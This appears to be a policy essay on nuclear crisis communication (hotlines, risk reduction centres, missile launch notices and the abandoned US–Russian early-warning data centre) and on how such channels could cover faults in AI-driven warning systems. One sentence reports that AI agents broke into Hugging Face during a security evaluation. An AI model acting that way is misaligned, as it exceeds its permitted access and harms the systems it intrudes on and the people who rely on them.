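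Schelling thought words would usually not be enough in an emergency. If a nuclear weapon exploded by accident on a Soviet base, a quick message that Moscow knew it was an accident might calm both sides. But in most cases, a state accused of attacking would have to prove something about where its forces were. He suggested it might "parade" its aircraft in front of the other side's radar, or demonstrate that it was not taking the other steps that would accompany an all-out attack.

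A government whose warning software had failed could likewise tell its rival about the fault, order its bombers to shut down their engines where satellites could see them, and leave its other forces in their normal positions. The rival would still not know anything for certain about the software, but it would have evidence about the forces that had responded to its warning. Schelling also advised setting up such arrangements in advance, with spare capacity, since nobody can design them in the few hours or minutes of a crisis.

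The argument depends on each side believing that the other fears an accident more than it wants to surprise its rival. This is easy to believe on a quiet day in peacetime. During a war between the two states, a message saying that computers had failed would reassure much less, because an attacker would say the same thing.

### What the models can and cannot show

Models like these help identify which assumptions an argument needs. Fearon's leaders, for example, never bluff, because each of his signals works in only one way. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilising an army both costs money and improves the chance of winning. When he includes both effects in one model, bluffing becomes possible. A disclosure about AI might also have two effects, such as reassuring a rival about accidents while alarming it about the speed of the discloser's forces.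 A model that included only one of them could give the wrong answer.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to signals roughly as the theory predicts. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects. Coe and Vaynman's historical cases, which involve about 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, are closer to how governments behave. But those cases concern weapons programmes, armies and fleets, which are easier to observe than the software in a command post.

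Analysts would have to estimate the 30% and the 80% in the worked example from intelligence and a rival's past conduct, because no model can supply them, and analysts in the same capital might disagree. Governments also don't always reason as the models require. In his textbook *International Relations Theory*, Kydd calls the assumption that states are rational "clearly false, as a descriptive matter", though he thinks it may be close enough in some contexts.

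The models discussed here also assume that the sender knows the truth about itself, which a government might not. Its contractors could add a machine-learning component to a warning system without senior officials understanding what it does, and a minister could then declare in good faith that people make every important judgement. Raising the penalty for lying would not prevent this honest mistake.

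## The record of hotlines and risk reduction centres

Schelling, who advised governments to prepare for emergencies in advance, helped start the best-known example, the Moscow-Washington hotline. According to Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, he and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin were the first to suggest a direct link between the Soviet and American leaders to American officials, in 1958. The two governments did not agree to set one up until June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Soviet diplomats in Washington had been giving their messages to a telegraph messenger, and their ambassador recalled that they could only pray he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (quoted in Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

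### The Moscow–Washington hotline

The hotline began as a pair of teleprinters because its designers feared that telephone calls would lead to mistranslations and hasty or angry remarks, whereas written text would give each side time to think. Messages went by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Later agreements replaced the cables with a satellite circuit (1971) and added image transmission (1984). Email, chat and video came more recently.

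The leaders first used the link in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. A message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 a.m., according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* about that day. It urged President Lyndon Johnson to use his influence with Israel. The Johnson Library, which holds Kosygin's *Original hotline message* (1967), records that the president replied at 8:57. By 10 June the two governments had exchanged 20 messages.

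Some of these messages did what the hotline's designers had hoped. On 6 June Johnson complained that the Soviet press was accusing American forces of taking part in the war, and pointed out that Kosygin knew where the American aircraft carriers were. Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had joined the fighting. The planes had not, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media. Two days later, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate, and Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt. In both cases, Soviet officers could check Johnson's words against what their own ships and radars observed.

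Other messages were less helpful. Simon and Simon suspect that Moscow drafted Kosygin's first message before the war began, perhaps to buy time for its Arab allies. Their case is circumstantial but plausible. The message was vague and mentioned only the fighting between Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had also been fighting for hours. On 10 June Kosygin threatened military action if Israel did not stop fighting. Simon and Simon mostly credit American officials for the peaceful outcome, because they kept calm and made no counter-threat.

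The two sides exchanged six messages that morning in little more than three hours, or roughly one every half hour, which is about how long an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. At that pace, leaders could not have cleared up a false alarm like those of 1979 and 1980 before a president had to decide whether to launch on warning.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a working group led by the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed that Washington and Moscow set up centres to watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and discuss doctrine and forces. The agreement the two governments signed on 15 September 1987 was narrower. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes the result as a secure link between the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry, mainly for notices that treaties required. CIA reports from the talks suggest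 that the Soviet side insisted on these limits.

Risk reduction centres exchange notices about weapons movements, inspections, exercises and missile launches, in formats that negotiators settle beforehand. Duty officers translate each notice and forward it to the relevant agencies. They also test the line every two hours by contacting the officers at the other end. By 2023 the American centre was exchanging messages with Russia and more than 50 other partners under 13 agreements.

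The centre sent and received about 6,300 messages in 2017 and about 5,000 in 2022, according to figures from its director. New START accounted for about 2,100 of the 2022 messages. Service and miscellaneous messages never exceeded 27 a year, so almost all the recorded traffic was of a kind that officials had planned for.

The most famous exception came on 11 September 2001. The United States had raised the alert level of its forces, and the attack on the Pentagon had cut the usual military link to Moscow. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, therefore used the centre to tell the Russian defence ministry about the alert and add that it was "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when the launch notice reached Russia's foreign ministry but not its radar crews. The comparison shows the value of a channel that reaches the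 people who need the message. But the 2001 message was easy to believe, because everyone could see why American forces were on alert.

Traffic with Russia has since collapsed. Moscow suspended New START in February 2023, and Hammer (2023) reported in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* that American officials expected the year's Russian notices to be less than 10% of the 2019 total. Both sides kept their centres staffed and continued to send notices of ballistic missile launches.

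The link appears to have survived the expiry of New START in February 2026. Russian officials have repeated their commitment to launch notices and nuclear crisis communication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In March, two members of Congress introduced *H.R. 8086* (2026), which would give the American centre a basis in law. The bill would require Russian and Mandarin linguists at all hours, according to a summary by congress.wiki, although China has no such link with Washington. The United States has also proposed nuclear crisis communication among the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the State Department said in May that there was no consensus on the idea.

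### Lines that nobody answered or used

The American and Chinese leaders have had a hotline since 1998, and their armed forces have had one since 2008, but neither guarantees that the other side will answer. On 1 April 2001, before the military line existed, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island, where China held them for eleven days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew China's senior officers, yet for hours he could not get them to take his calls.

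In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. In 2001 Chinese officers may have been waiting for their leaders to settle on a position, but in 2023 China chose to refuse the call. Better equipment would not have changed the outcome in either case.

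Contact between the American and Chinese militaries has sometimes worked better. In 2020 American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack. According to Ruhl, General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reportedly used the military line to promise his counterpart that he would call before any attack. A country planning a surprise attack could have made the same promise, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much the promise helped.

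India and Pakistan have a hotline between their directors general of military operations, whose staffs normally speak every week. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. Indian officers did not use the hotline to warn Pakistan. India acknowledged the accident two days later, after the Pakistani military had announced it, and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. In August it blamed the accident on three air force officers who had departed from standard procedures, and dismissed them.

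According to India's director general, Rajiv Ghai, he tried to contact his Pakistani counterpart over the hotline during the fighting of May 2025, soon after India's first strikes on 7 May, to explain them. Pakistan turned him away and warned that it would retaliate. On the afternoon of 10 May the Pakistani director general called him on the same line, and they agreed to stop firing within an hour and a half. By then other governments were also pressing for a ceasefire, and the Congressional Research Service lists this episode among those in which the United States helped to reduce the risk. The two armies used the hotline to set the terms and time of the ceasefire, but it may have had little to do with their decision to stop.

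### When a line helps

A hotline needs staff at both ends who can read a message as soon as it arrives. The risk reduction centres have them, and the two-hourly tests would quickly show if nobody was on duty. The staff also need the authority to act. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call the routine notices "in essence preauthorized", because duty officers can send them without asking a minister to pick up the telephone. Prueher's experience in 2001 suggests that calls can go unanswered when officers must wait for instructions.

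Routine use keeps the equipment working and gives each side confidence that a message is authentic. There is weaker evidence that it makes governments talk in a crisis. India and Pakistan were using their hotlines routinely in 2022, yet India said nothing for two days. In 1967, Johnson and Kosygin communicated well enough over a machine that no leader had used in a crisis before.

Hotlines seem to depend most on whether both governments want to communicate. The India–Pakistan line had the same equipment and officers on 7 May 2025 as on 10 May, but both armies wanted an agreement only on 10 May. A hotline is therefore best suited to accidents that neither side wants to escalate. Even then, the side at fault has to accept the embarrassment of calling first.

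The refused call of 2023 shows that installing a hotline does not guarantee a conversation. Crises that ended peacefully cannot show that a hotline prevented a war, because nobody can rerun them without it. The public record is also skewed, since refusals become public when the rejected side complains, while a quiet success may stay classified for decades. Simon and Simon count eleven known uses of the Moscow hotline during the Cold War, but scholars have ready access to the messages from only one. Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that risk reduction centres prevented an accidental escalation, even though Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, strongly favours them.

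### The proposed US–China line for AI incidents

Ruhl suggested in 2024 that Washington and Beijing create an AI hotline or agree to discuss AI incidents over their existing lines. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (May 2026) proposed adding emergencies caused by AI to the two countries' crisis procedures and exercises. The two countries agreed on an incident channel that September. The White House text refers to "SI incidents", after "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

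That makes the channel's scope sound broader, but it does not settle whether nuclear warning systems are included. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of serious incidents involving either country's models. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. A fault in missile-warning software could fall under either arrangement, and officials could lose minutes working out which one to use.

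So far the plan does not clearly meet any of the conditions. In mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or how the recipient should respond, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Authority may be a particular difficulty in Beijing, since Gottemoeller and Zhukov observe that the Chinese government is not used to routine communications without constant supervision from above.

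Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that a habit of using such channels would take time to build. Godek and Elmgren offer the most developed plan for building one in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Their proposed dialogue, modelled partly on the two countries' talks about military safety at sea, would include shared definitions, regular exchanges of information, procedures for notifying each other of incidents and a joint review after each incident. The reviews would be especially useful because they would give officials a reason to talk after a small failure that threatened nobody.

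It is hard to judge whether China wants to be reached. It agreed to the channel, but Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a leading Beijing university, says China has yet to set out a clear public agenda for the talks.

### What a caller could say about an AI fault

Ruhl imagines an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington telling the Chinese military that whatever the drone is doing is unintended. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) raises the possibility of an AI system launching a cyberattack against the wrong target. In either case, the caller could explain what had happened and say it was unintended, but might not know why it had happened.

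Investigations into AI behaviour can be slow and inconclusive. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The independent evaluator METR published its investigation in August but could report only what the agents' main motive seemed to be, and someone using a hotline in the first hour of an incident would know far less.

Even with older technology, nobody at NORAD could have told Moscow on 3 June 1980 why missiles had appeared on the screens, but engineers eventually found the bad chip and could replace it. With a learned classifier, they might find only that certain combinations of cloud and sunlight tended to mislead it, and they could not rule out others. India's changing account of the BrahMos accident is another reason for callers to avoid early explanations, because a government that confidently gives the wrong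 cause makes its next message harder to believe.

A useful first message would focus on the effects of the error and the orders given in response. For example, the caller could say that a warning program had reported an attack at 03:10, that officers had judged the report false and disconnected the program, and that bomber crews had started their engines but were now shutting them down. The caller could admit that the cause was unknown and promise an update within the hour. A rival with satellites could check the claim about the bombers, much as Soviet ships checked Johnson's claim in 1967.

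The two governments could agree on a form for such a message in advance and let duty officers send it. The United States and Russia set a precedent for using an old channel for software issues in 2013, when they began exchanging notices about cyber security through their risk reduction centres.

Such a notice depends on somebody recognising the fault. Officers who believed a false warning would be preparing their forces to respond and have no error to report. Their leaders could still use the line to ask the supposed attacker whether it had launched anything. But a real attacker would also say no, so the answer would help only if it came with the kind of visible proof that Schelling recommended.

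## Advance notice of missile launches

Since 1971, an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war has obliged Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately if their missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications. This duty applies only when the event could create a risk of nuclear war, which the state whose system raised the alarm must judge for itself. Each side must also immediately report any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

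The same agreement contains an early rule on announcing missile tests. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of such rules written for the Pacific Forum, a Hawaii think tank, traces both this rule and the one on alarm notices to American proposals in the arms talks of the time. Governments have kept much better public records of launch notices than of alarm notices, so launch notices are the best evidence of what a routine exchange of warnings can achieve.

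### What the agreements require

The 1971 rule covers only missiles that will fly beyond national territory in the direction of the other party, so the Soviet Union could fire a missile from one end of its territory to the other without telling anyone. The 1988 launch notification agreement requires each side to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the impact area. For a launch at sea, it only has to name a quadrant of the ocean or a body of water, which keeps the submarine's position secret. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay requires no new message.

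Negotiators first drafted this rule for START, the treaty on cutting strategic weapons. In May 1988 the two sides already had very similar wording, and the United States proposed making the rule a separate agreement, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). The two foreign ministers signed it about two weeks later, while START took another three years.

The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, a voluntary code with about 150 member states, extended the practice to space rockets and to ballistic missiles in general. Members are supposed to announce the class of rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction, but the code sets no minimum period of notice. They also declare each year the number and class of rockets they launched. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that the code has no mechanism for verifying any of this.

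India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other before testing surface-to-surface ballistic missiles. Each must give at least three days' notice before the start of a five-day launch window. The missile may not cross the border or the Line of Control in Kashmir, and it must land at least 75 kilometres from either. The notice reveals very little, because the standard form, in the signed text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2005), has blanks only for the names of the two governments and the dates of the window. The rest of the form affirms that the launch site, impact area and trajectory comply with the agreement. Pakistani officers learn more from the public warnings that India must also issue to aircraft and ships.

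China and Russia agreed in 2009 to notify each other of launches in advance, and have extended the agreement until December 2030, as TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported. It covers all their space launches, but covers ballistic missiles only if they have a range of more than 2,000 kilometres and are fired roughly towards the other country. Alberque and colleagues explain that Russia wanted the agreement because most Chinese tests of intercontinental missiles flew in its direction. The two countries confirm each launch within 48 hours after it takes place, and each may leave two launches a year unannounced.

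| Agreement | Launches covered | Minimum notice | Details of the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1971 | Missiles leaving national territory towards the other side | None stated | None stated |
| US–Soviet, 1988 | All intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 24 hours | Date, launch area, impact area |
| Hague Code, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | None stated | Class, window, launch area, direction |
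| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | Three days before a five-day window | Window, and a statement that the flight obeys the distance rules |
| China–Russia, 2009 | Longer-range ballistic missiles fired towards the other side, and all space rockets | 24 hours | Class, date, time, launch area, and impact area or direction |

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

The best-known failure of a launch notice involved a launch that no agreement in force at the time covered. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the island of Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but nobody passed the notice on from the Russian foreign ministry to the crews of the early-warning radars.

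A radar in north-western Russia detected a multistage rocket climbing from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where Russian officers expected American missile submarines to patrol. An attack could have begun with a single missile, because one warhead exploding at high altitude might have blinded the radars before a larger salvo arrived. The crew reported the rocket to their superiors, and the alert reached the briefcase that linked President Boris Yeltsin to his nuclear commanders. Officers tracked the rocket for several minutes until they could tell it was heading away from Russia. It came down near the Arctic islands of Svalbard.

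Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. Alberque and colleagues write that Russian officers mistook the rocket for an attack by American submarines, and popular histories often rank the episode among the closest the world has come to nuclear war. Yeltsin encouraged that view by announcing the next day that he had used his briefcase for the first time. The calmer interpretation is that the system worked, because officers reported an object they could not identify to their leaders and ruled out an attack, and that a Russian president was unlikely to start a nuclear war over one rocket. Without the Russian duty logs, outsiders cannot tell how seriously anyone in the chain of command considered retaliating.

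### Which notices survived New START

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the 1988 agreement remained in force because negotiators had made it separate from the arms treaties. A 1989 agreement, under which each side gives 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers, also remained in force. Only the notices required by New START lapsed, such as reports that a state had moved, converted or destroyed missiles and bombers. Russia had largely stopped sending these in 2023.

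Alberque and colleagues infer that both countries have continued to announce their missile launches since the treaty expired, because neither has accused the other of stopping. The absence of complaints is stronger evidence here than it would normally be, because both countries have satellites that would detect an unannounced launch and both have publicly complained about lapses under other arrangements.

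Russia also notified the United States in November 2024 before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Countries usually give notice of a launch so that rivals know the missile is only a test. This notice came before a real attack, and it was useful to Washington because it let US officials know that the missile was not headed for the United States.

Compliance with the Hague Code has been less steady. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States and others were not doing the same. The United States agreed in 2010 to announce its commercial and NASA space launches and "the majority" of its intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, according to The Moscow Times. Exemptions like these weaken the practice because a warning officer who sees an unannounced launch cannot tell whether it is an exempt test or an attack.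 China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel have never joined the code.

India and Pakistan have each complained that the other failed to announce tests. Their agreement does not apply to cruise missiles or surface-to-air missiles, and India tested two surface-to-air missiles on the day it signed, as Arms Control Today reported. The agreement also did not cover the BrahMos cruise missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022, though advance notice of an accidental launch would have been impossible in any case.

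### China's Pacific tests

China has no launch notification agreement with the United States. In September 2024, however, it notified several countries before firing an intercontinental missile that flew more than 11,000 kilometres and landed in the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. The countries notified reportedly included the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. French Polynesia complained that it had received no notice.

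On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a ballistic missile into the South Pacific. An American official told Reuters that China had given only a few hours' notice, with too little detail, and had fallen well short of the standards of the other P5 states. Australia and New Zealand also said they had received too little warning, according to ABC News' *China's ballistic missile launch was a message for the US* (2026). At a disarmament conference in Geneva that August, another American official said that some affected countries had received no notice and the rest "only two hours' notice at best". China's representative, Li Chijiang, replied that his government had notified the United States and others and had acted responsibly, according to *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026).

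Both statements could be true, since no agreement between the two countries specifies how early a notice must come. In a joint statement, the United States and 40 other states called on all countries, particularly those with nuclear weapons, to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests and space launches. They asked for each notice to include the class of missile, the planned time, the launch area and the direction. Sputnik's *美國及另外40國呼籲對發射彈道導彈進行提前通報* (2026) lists the signatories, which include Britain and France but not Russia. Li rejected the statement and described China's notices as a matter of goodwill, according to the state-run Global Times.

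The amount of notice needed depends on its purpose. Ships and airlines need time to change course, but a warning centre needs only enough time to tell the officers on duty, so two hours' notice could have prevented a false alarm in the United States if the message went to the right people. Short notice might also suit China, because it gives a rival little time to move ships and aircraft into position to watch. Alberque and colleagues suggest that China avoids a formal agreement partly for fear of alerting American intelligence. They also think its interest in notices may grow as it builds its own early-warning system, because an unexpected launch could then alarm its own crews.

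### Why launch notices last

Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow agreements aimed at a real security concern tend to endure, while more ambitious and intrusive ones often fail. For example, American and Russian plans to share data from their warning sensors were never carried out. The sample is small, and the narrow agreements may have survived because they required little of governments. Their survival shows that governments can tolerate them, but it doesn't show that they have prevented a war.

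Launch notices are easier to check than a general promise about human control. If the missile flies somewhere other than announced, the recipient will know within minutes of the launch, and if it never flies, the recipient will know by the end of the announced window. A rival would probably detect a false notice, and its satellites would also see a launch made without notice. Because the rival would see the launch anyway, announcing it gives away little more than the timing, and preparing the notice takes an official only a few minutes.

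An attacker could still announce a test as cover for a first strike. Sensors would expose the deception once the missile turned towards a real target, but that might leave the victim only minutes to respond. Notice of a single test is reassuring largely because a nuclear first strike would usually involve many missiles. Notice of 40 launches in one afternoon would alarm any recipient, even if the coordinates were accurate. For this reason, Alberque and colleagues consider it a weakness that the India–Pakistan rules allow several launches in one window.

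### What a notice about software would lack

For AI, a state might give notice of a major change to its warning system. Suppose the United States told Russia that it would replace a rule-based missile tracker with a learned classifier on 1 March. Russian satellites could not detect whether the United States had made the change that day, made it in January without saying so, or never made it. Russia would need a spy or a leak to discover a false notice or an unannounced change.

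Such a notice would also carry more risk for the United States, because Russia would learn when American operators were using an unfamiliar program. The United States could wait six months before announcing the change, but Russian officers would then not have the information during the first months, when faults are probably most likely to appear.

The two governments would also have to decide what counts as a major change. A launch is a single event, but engineers may alter software every week, and retraining an existing model on new data could affect its behaviour more than installing a new one. A threshold based on the software's role would be easier to apply. For example, states could give notice whenever a machine-learning system became able to trigger an alert by itself or operators lost access to the unprocessed sensor data.

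A bigger problem is that the recipient might not know what to do with the information. A radar crew that receives a launch notice can expect a rocket from a certain place in a certain period, but notice of a software update gives the crew nothing to look for. States could partly solve this by announcing tests of their warning systems instead. A notice might specify that operators will run simulated attacks through the network during a four-day window, and that bomber crews may start their engines but will not take off. The rival could check the part about the bombers. In 1979, when a test scenario entered NORAD's live computers, such a notice would have given Soviet officers an innocent explanation for any American alert they detected. But these notices would also give a rival a reason to dismiss real preparations for an attack, so the announcing state would have to keep the window short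 and limit the permitted activity.

Notice of an incident is closer to a launch notice, because some incidents cause force movements that satellites can see. It also has a legal basis in the 1971 agreement, although the agreement's wording on detecting unidentified objects does not clearly cover every warning error. A classifier that mistakes sunlight on clouds for a rocket plume has arguably detected an unidentified object. When a faulty chip caused screens to show nonexistent missiles in 1980, no sensor had detected anything. If a classifier wrongly discards the track of a real test missile, the operators may never learn that there was something to report.

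Washington and Moscow could settle the first two cases without a new treaty by agreeing in writing that the duty includes false warnings from their own computers. They amended a related agreement in this way in 1973, when they extended their 1972 rules on incidents at sea to non-military ships. A US-Russian understanding would not bind China, which has no comparable agreement with the United States.

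## Shared early-warning data and the Joint Data Exchange Center

A launch notice describes what a state plans to fire. In the late 1990s the United States and Russia tried to go further by sharing what their warning satellites and radars had detected. They succeeded for a few weeks around the start of 2000, though only the United States supplied electronic data.

### The temporary centre in Colorado

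At a Moscow summit in September 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share information on missile launches. American officials were worried about Russia's warning system, which had decayed since the Soviet collapse. Steinbruner, in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, explains that Russia, unlike the United States, could not continuously monitor every attack route with even one kind of sensor. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, warned that the breakdown of Russia's warning networks was making an accidental nuclear war more likely. Improving Russia's warning data was therefore in the United States' own interest.

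Talks stopped in spring 1999, when Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. They resumed because many computers stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that some would fail when 1999 became 2000. On 13 September 1999 the two defence ministers, William Cohen and Igor Sergeyev, agreed to open a temporary centre at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado (Kozaryn, 1999, *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*). Sergeyev signed even though, as Energy Daily reported, he told Cohen that the Kosovo crisis had thrown relations "way back".

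According to Steinbruner, eighteen Russian officers worked at the centre. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) describes crews of three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. The crews received data from NORAD. For each launch, the Americans would share seven facts: the time and place of launch, the missile's direction, the time and place of impact, its type, and whether it was alone. The officers were supposed to discuss any sign of a launch with one another and report it to Moscow over a secure telephone line.

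Before midnight on New Year's Eve, the crews detected three Scud missiles that Russian forces had fired at Chechnya. The centre was meant to monitor missiles with a range of at least 500 kilometres, and the Scuds flew less than that. Russian officers on an American base saw American sensor data on their own army's attack, and learned that the sensors could detect smaller missiles than the agreement required. The centre kept working despite the two governments' quarrel over the war.

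The centre opened less than four months after the ministers signed. Government Executive's *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center* (1999) gave an expected cost of about $8 million, while the Los Angeles Times put it at $4.5 million. The centre was good evidence that officers from both countries could work in the same room from shared data, but it was an easy test. Russia declined to contribute any electronic warning data, although its officers could relay information by telephone. No computer produced a false warning of an attack, so nobody found out whether Moscow would have believed American data showing that there was none.

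### The June 2000 memorandum

On 4 June 2000, Clinton and Russia's new president, Vladimir Putin, signed an agreement for a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center. This time both countries would supply data. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) gives the format for reporting a launch.

| Item | Detail in the report |
|---|---|
| Launch time | To the minute |
| Launch place | To one minute of latitude and longitude, or less than two kilometres |
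| Missile type | General class, such as intercontinental or submarine-launched |
| Direction | To one degree |
| Impact area | Format to be agreed later |
| Impact time | To the minute, if known |
| Number | Single or multiple |

Each country would process its sensor data and pass on the results in "near real time, if possible", without identifying the satellite or radar that had produced them. According to Steinbruner, Russia would have received essentially what the United States had long sent its allies. The reports would have been too coarse for planning a response. For example, one degree of direction is about 110 kilometres wide at a distance of 10,000 kilometres, and "multiple" could mean two missiles or two hundred.

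The exchange would have grown in three phases. The first would have covered the two countries' own intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles and nearly all their space launches. The second would have added their other ballistic missiles with a range above 1,500 kilometres or a peak altitude above 500 kilometres. In the third, each side would also have reported other countries' missiles heading over or towards either of them, and any foreign launch that might confuse the other's warning system. A research rocket like the one launched from Norway in 1995 would have fallen outside the first phase because it was neither a long-range weapon nor a satellite launcher, though either side could have reported it voluntarily.

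Negotiators also tasked the centre with resolving "ambiguous situations", but left the procedure to a joint commission that would normally meet twice a year. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) reported that Russian data would appear on one display and American data on another, so that officers could compare them by eye. Suppose the Russian display had shown a missile rising from the Norwegian Sea and the American one had shown nothing. The Russian officer could have asked the American at the next desk about it, and both could have consulted their national warning centres. But the American could not have told the Russian which sensors supplied the American display, or whether any of them had been covering that part of the sea.

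The centre was to occupy a disused school building at 16 Tayninskaya Street, Moscow. Six crews, each with two Americans and two Russians, would take turns on duty. The full staff would have been 16 Americans and 81 Russians, including 50 security personnel and six kitchen workers. The two governments planned to share the costs equally and to finish construction by June 2001 for about $7 million.

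In December 2000 the United States and Russia signed a further memorandum on advance notice of launches. The Russian foreign ministry's summary, in the Acronym Institute's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000), places the new notification system at the Moscow centre. The centre did not yet exist, so a fairly simple exchange of notices depended on its being built.

### Why the centre never opened

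The June memorandum postponed the question of taxes and customs duties until the governments had designed the centre, and barred construction until they had agreed on liability for damage. Bleek's *Fire Shuts Down Russian Early-Warning System* reported in spring 2001 that Russian officials then insisted that American contractors pay import duties and taxes on the renovation, and refused to exempt them from liability. According to Fox News, American officials did not want to set a precedent that might cause trouble elsewhere. By June of that year the building stood abandoned.

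By then George W. Bush had become president, and his administration was reviewing Clinton's agreements with Russia and wanted to build missile defences that Russia strongly opposed. Admiral James Ellis later told reporters that cost-sharing and liability were still holding up the centre, according to Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*. *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (Collina, 2010) attributes the first delays to tax and liability issues and the later ones to Russian concern about missile defence.

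Russia and the United States returned to the idea several times. In 2007 Russia offered to share data from its radars in Azerbaijan and southern Russia, which were well placed to observe Iranian missile tests. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised in July 2009 to intensify talks on the Moscow centre, but Joshua Pollack pointed out in Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Statement on Missile Defense Issues* (2009) that their statement did not reflect any real understanding. They made a similar promise on 24 June 2010, twenty days after the memorandum's original ten-year term had ended. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, American negotiators also discussed a "Joint Data Fusion Center" with Russia as part of cooperation on missile defence.

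Relations then deteriorated much further, and Russia and the United States suspended senior military dialogue shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, they agreed to resume it, as reported in AFP's *Russia, US agree to resume military contacts at Ukraine talks* (2026).

Some of the evidence suggests that tax law stopped the centre. The Colorado centre was on an American base, where Russian customs officers had no authority, and it opened on time. The risk reduction centres that Gottemoeller and Zhukov studied kept working after 2022. They are in each country's own ministries, so neither government had to send builders to the other's capital. The American worry about precedent was also reasonable, since a concession on one small building might have affected more expensive projects.

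However, the legal dispute does not explain why neither government found a way around it. They could have kept the Colorado centre open or sent the same reports between existing command posts. The taxes on a $7 million project cannot have been large compared with each country's spending on nuclear forces. Under the memorandum, any dispute that the joint commission failed to settle within 30 days would go to the two governments, so senior officials had a way to address it. The governments had already solved a similar problem by giving the American staff the immunities of embassy employees.

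The history before the tax dispute also suggests a lack of interest. Steinbruner writes that officials prepared little for the 1998 announcement and tended to see it as symbolic. Russia had also broken off the talks once already, over Kosovo. Disputes over tax and liability were probably the immediate cause of the delay in 2000 and 2001, and they lasted because neither leadership wanted the centre enough to overrule its own lawyers. Russia may have had another motive. Some analysts told the Los Angeles Times that Russia did not want Americans to learn how badly its warning system had decayed, and a tax demand would have been a convenient way to delay the centre. No public document shows whether Russian officials used it that way.

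Russia still needs better early warning. *Early warning*, a survey of the Russian system, estimates that four of its new satellites may have been working in January 2026, and that reliable detection would probably take ten. Podvig, who tracks Russian nuclear forces, had written in December that only one appeared operational, then posted that the satellites might still be working. Even a specialist outside Russia cannot easily tell how much the system can detect.

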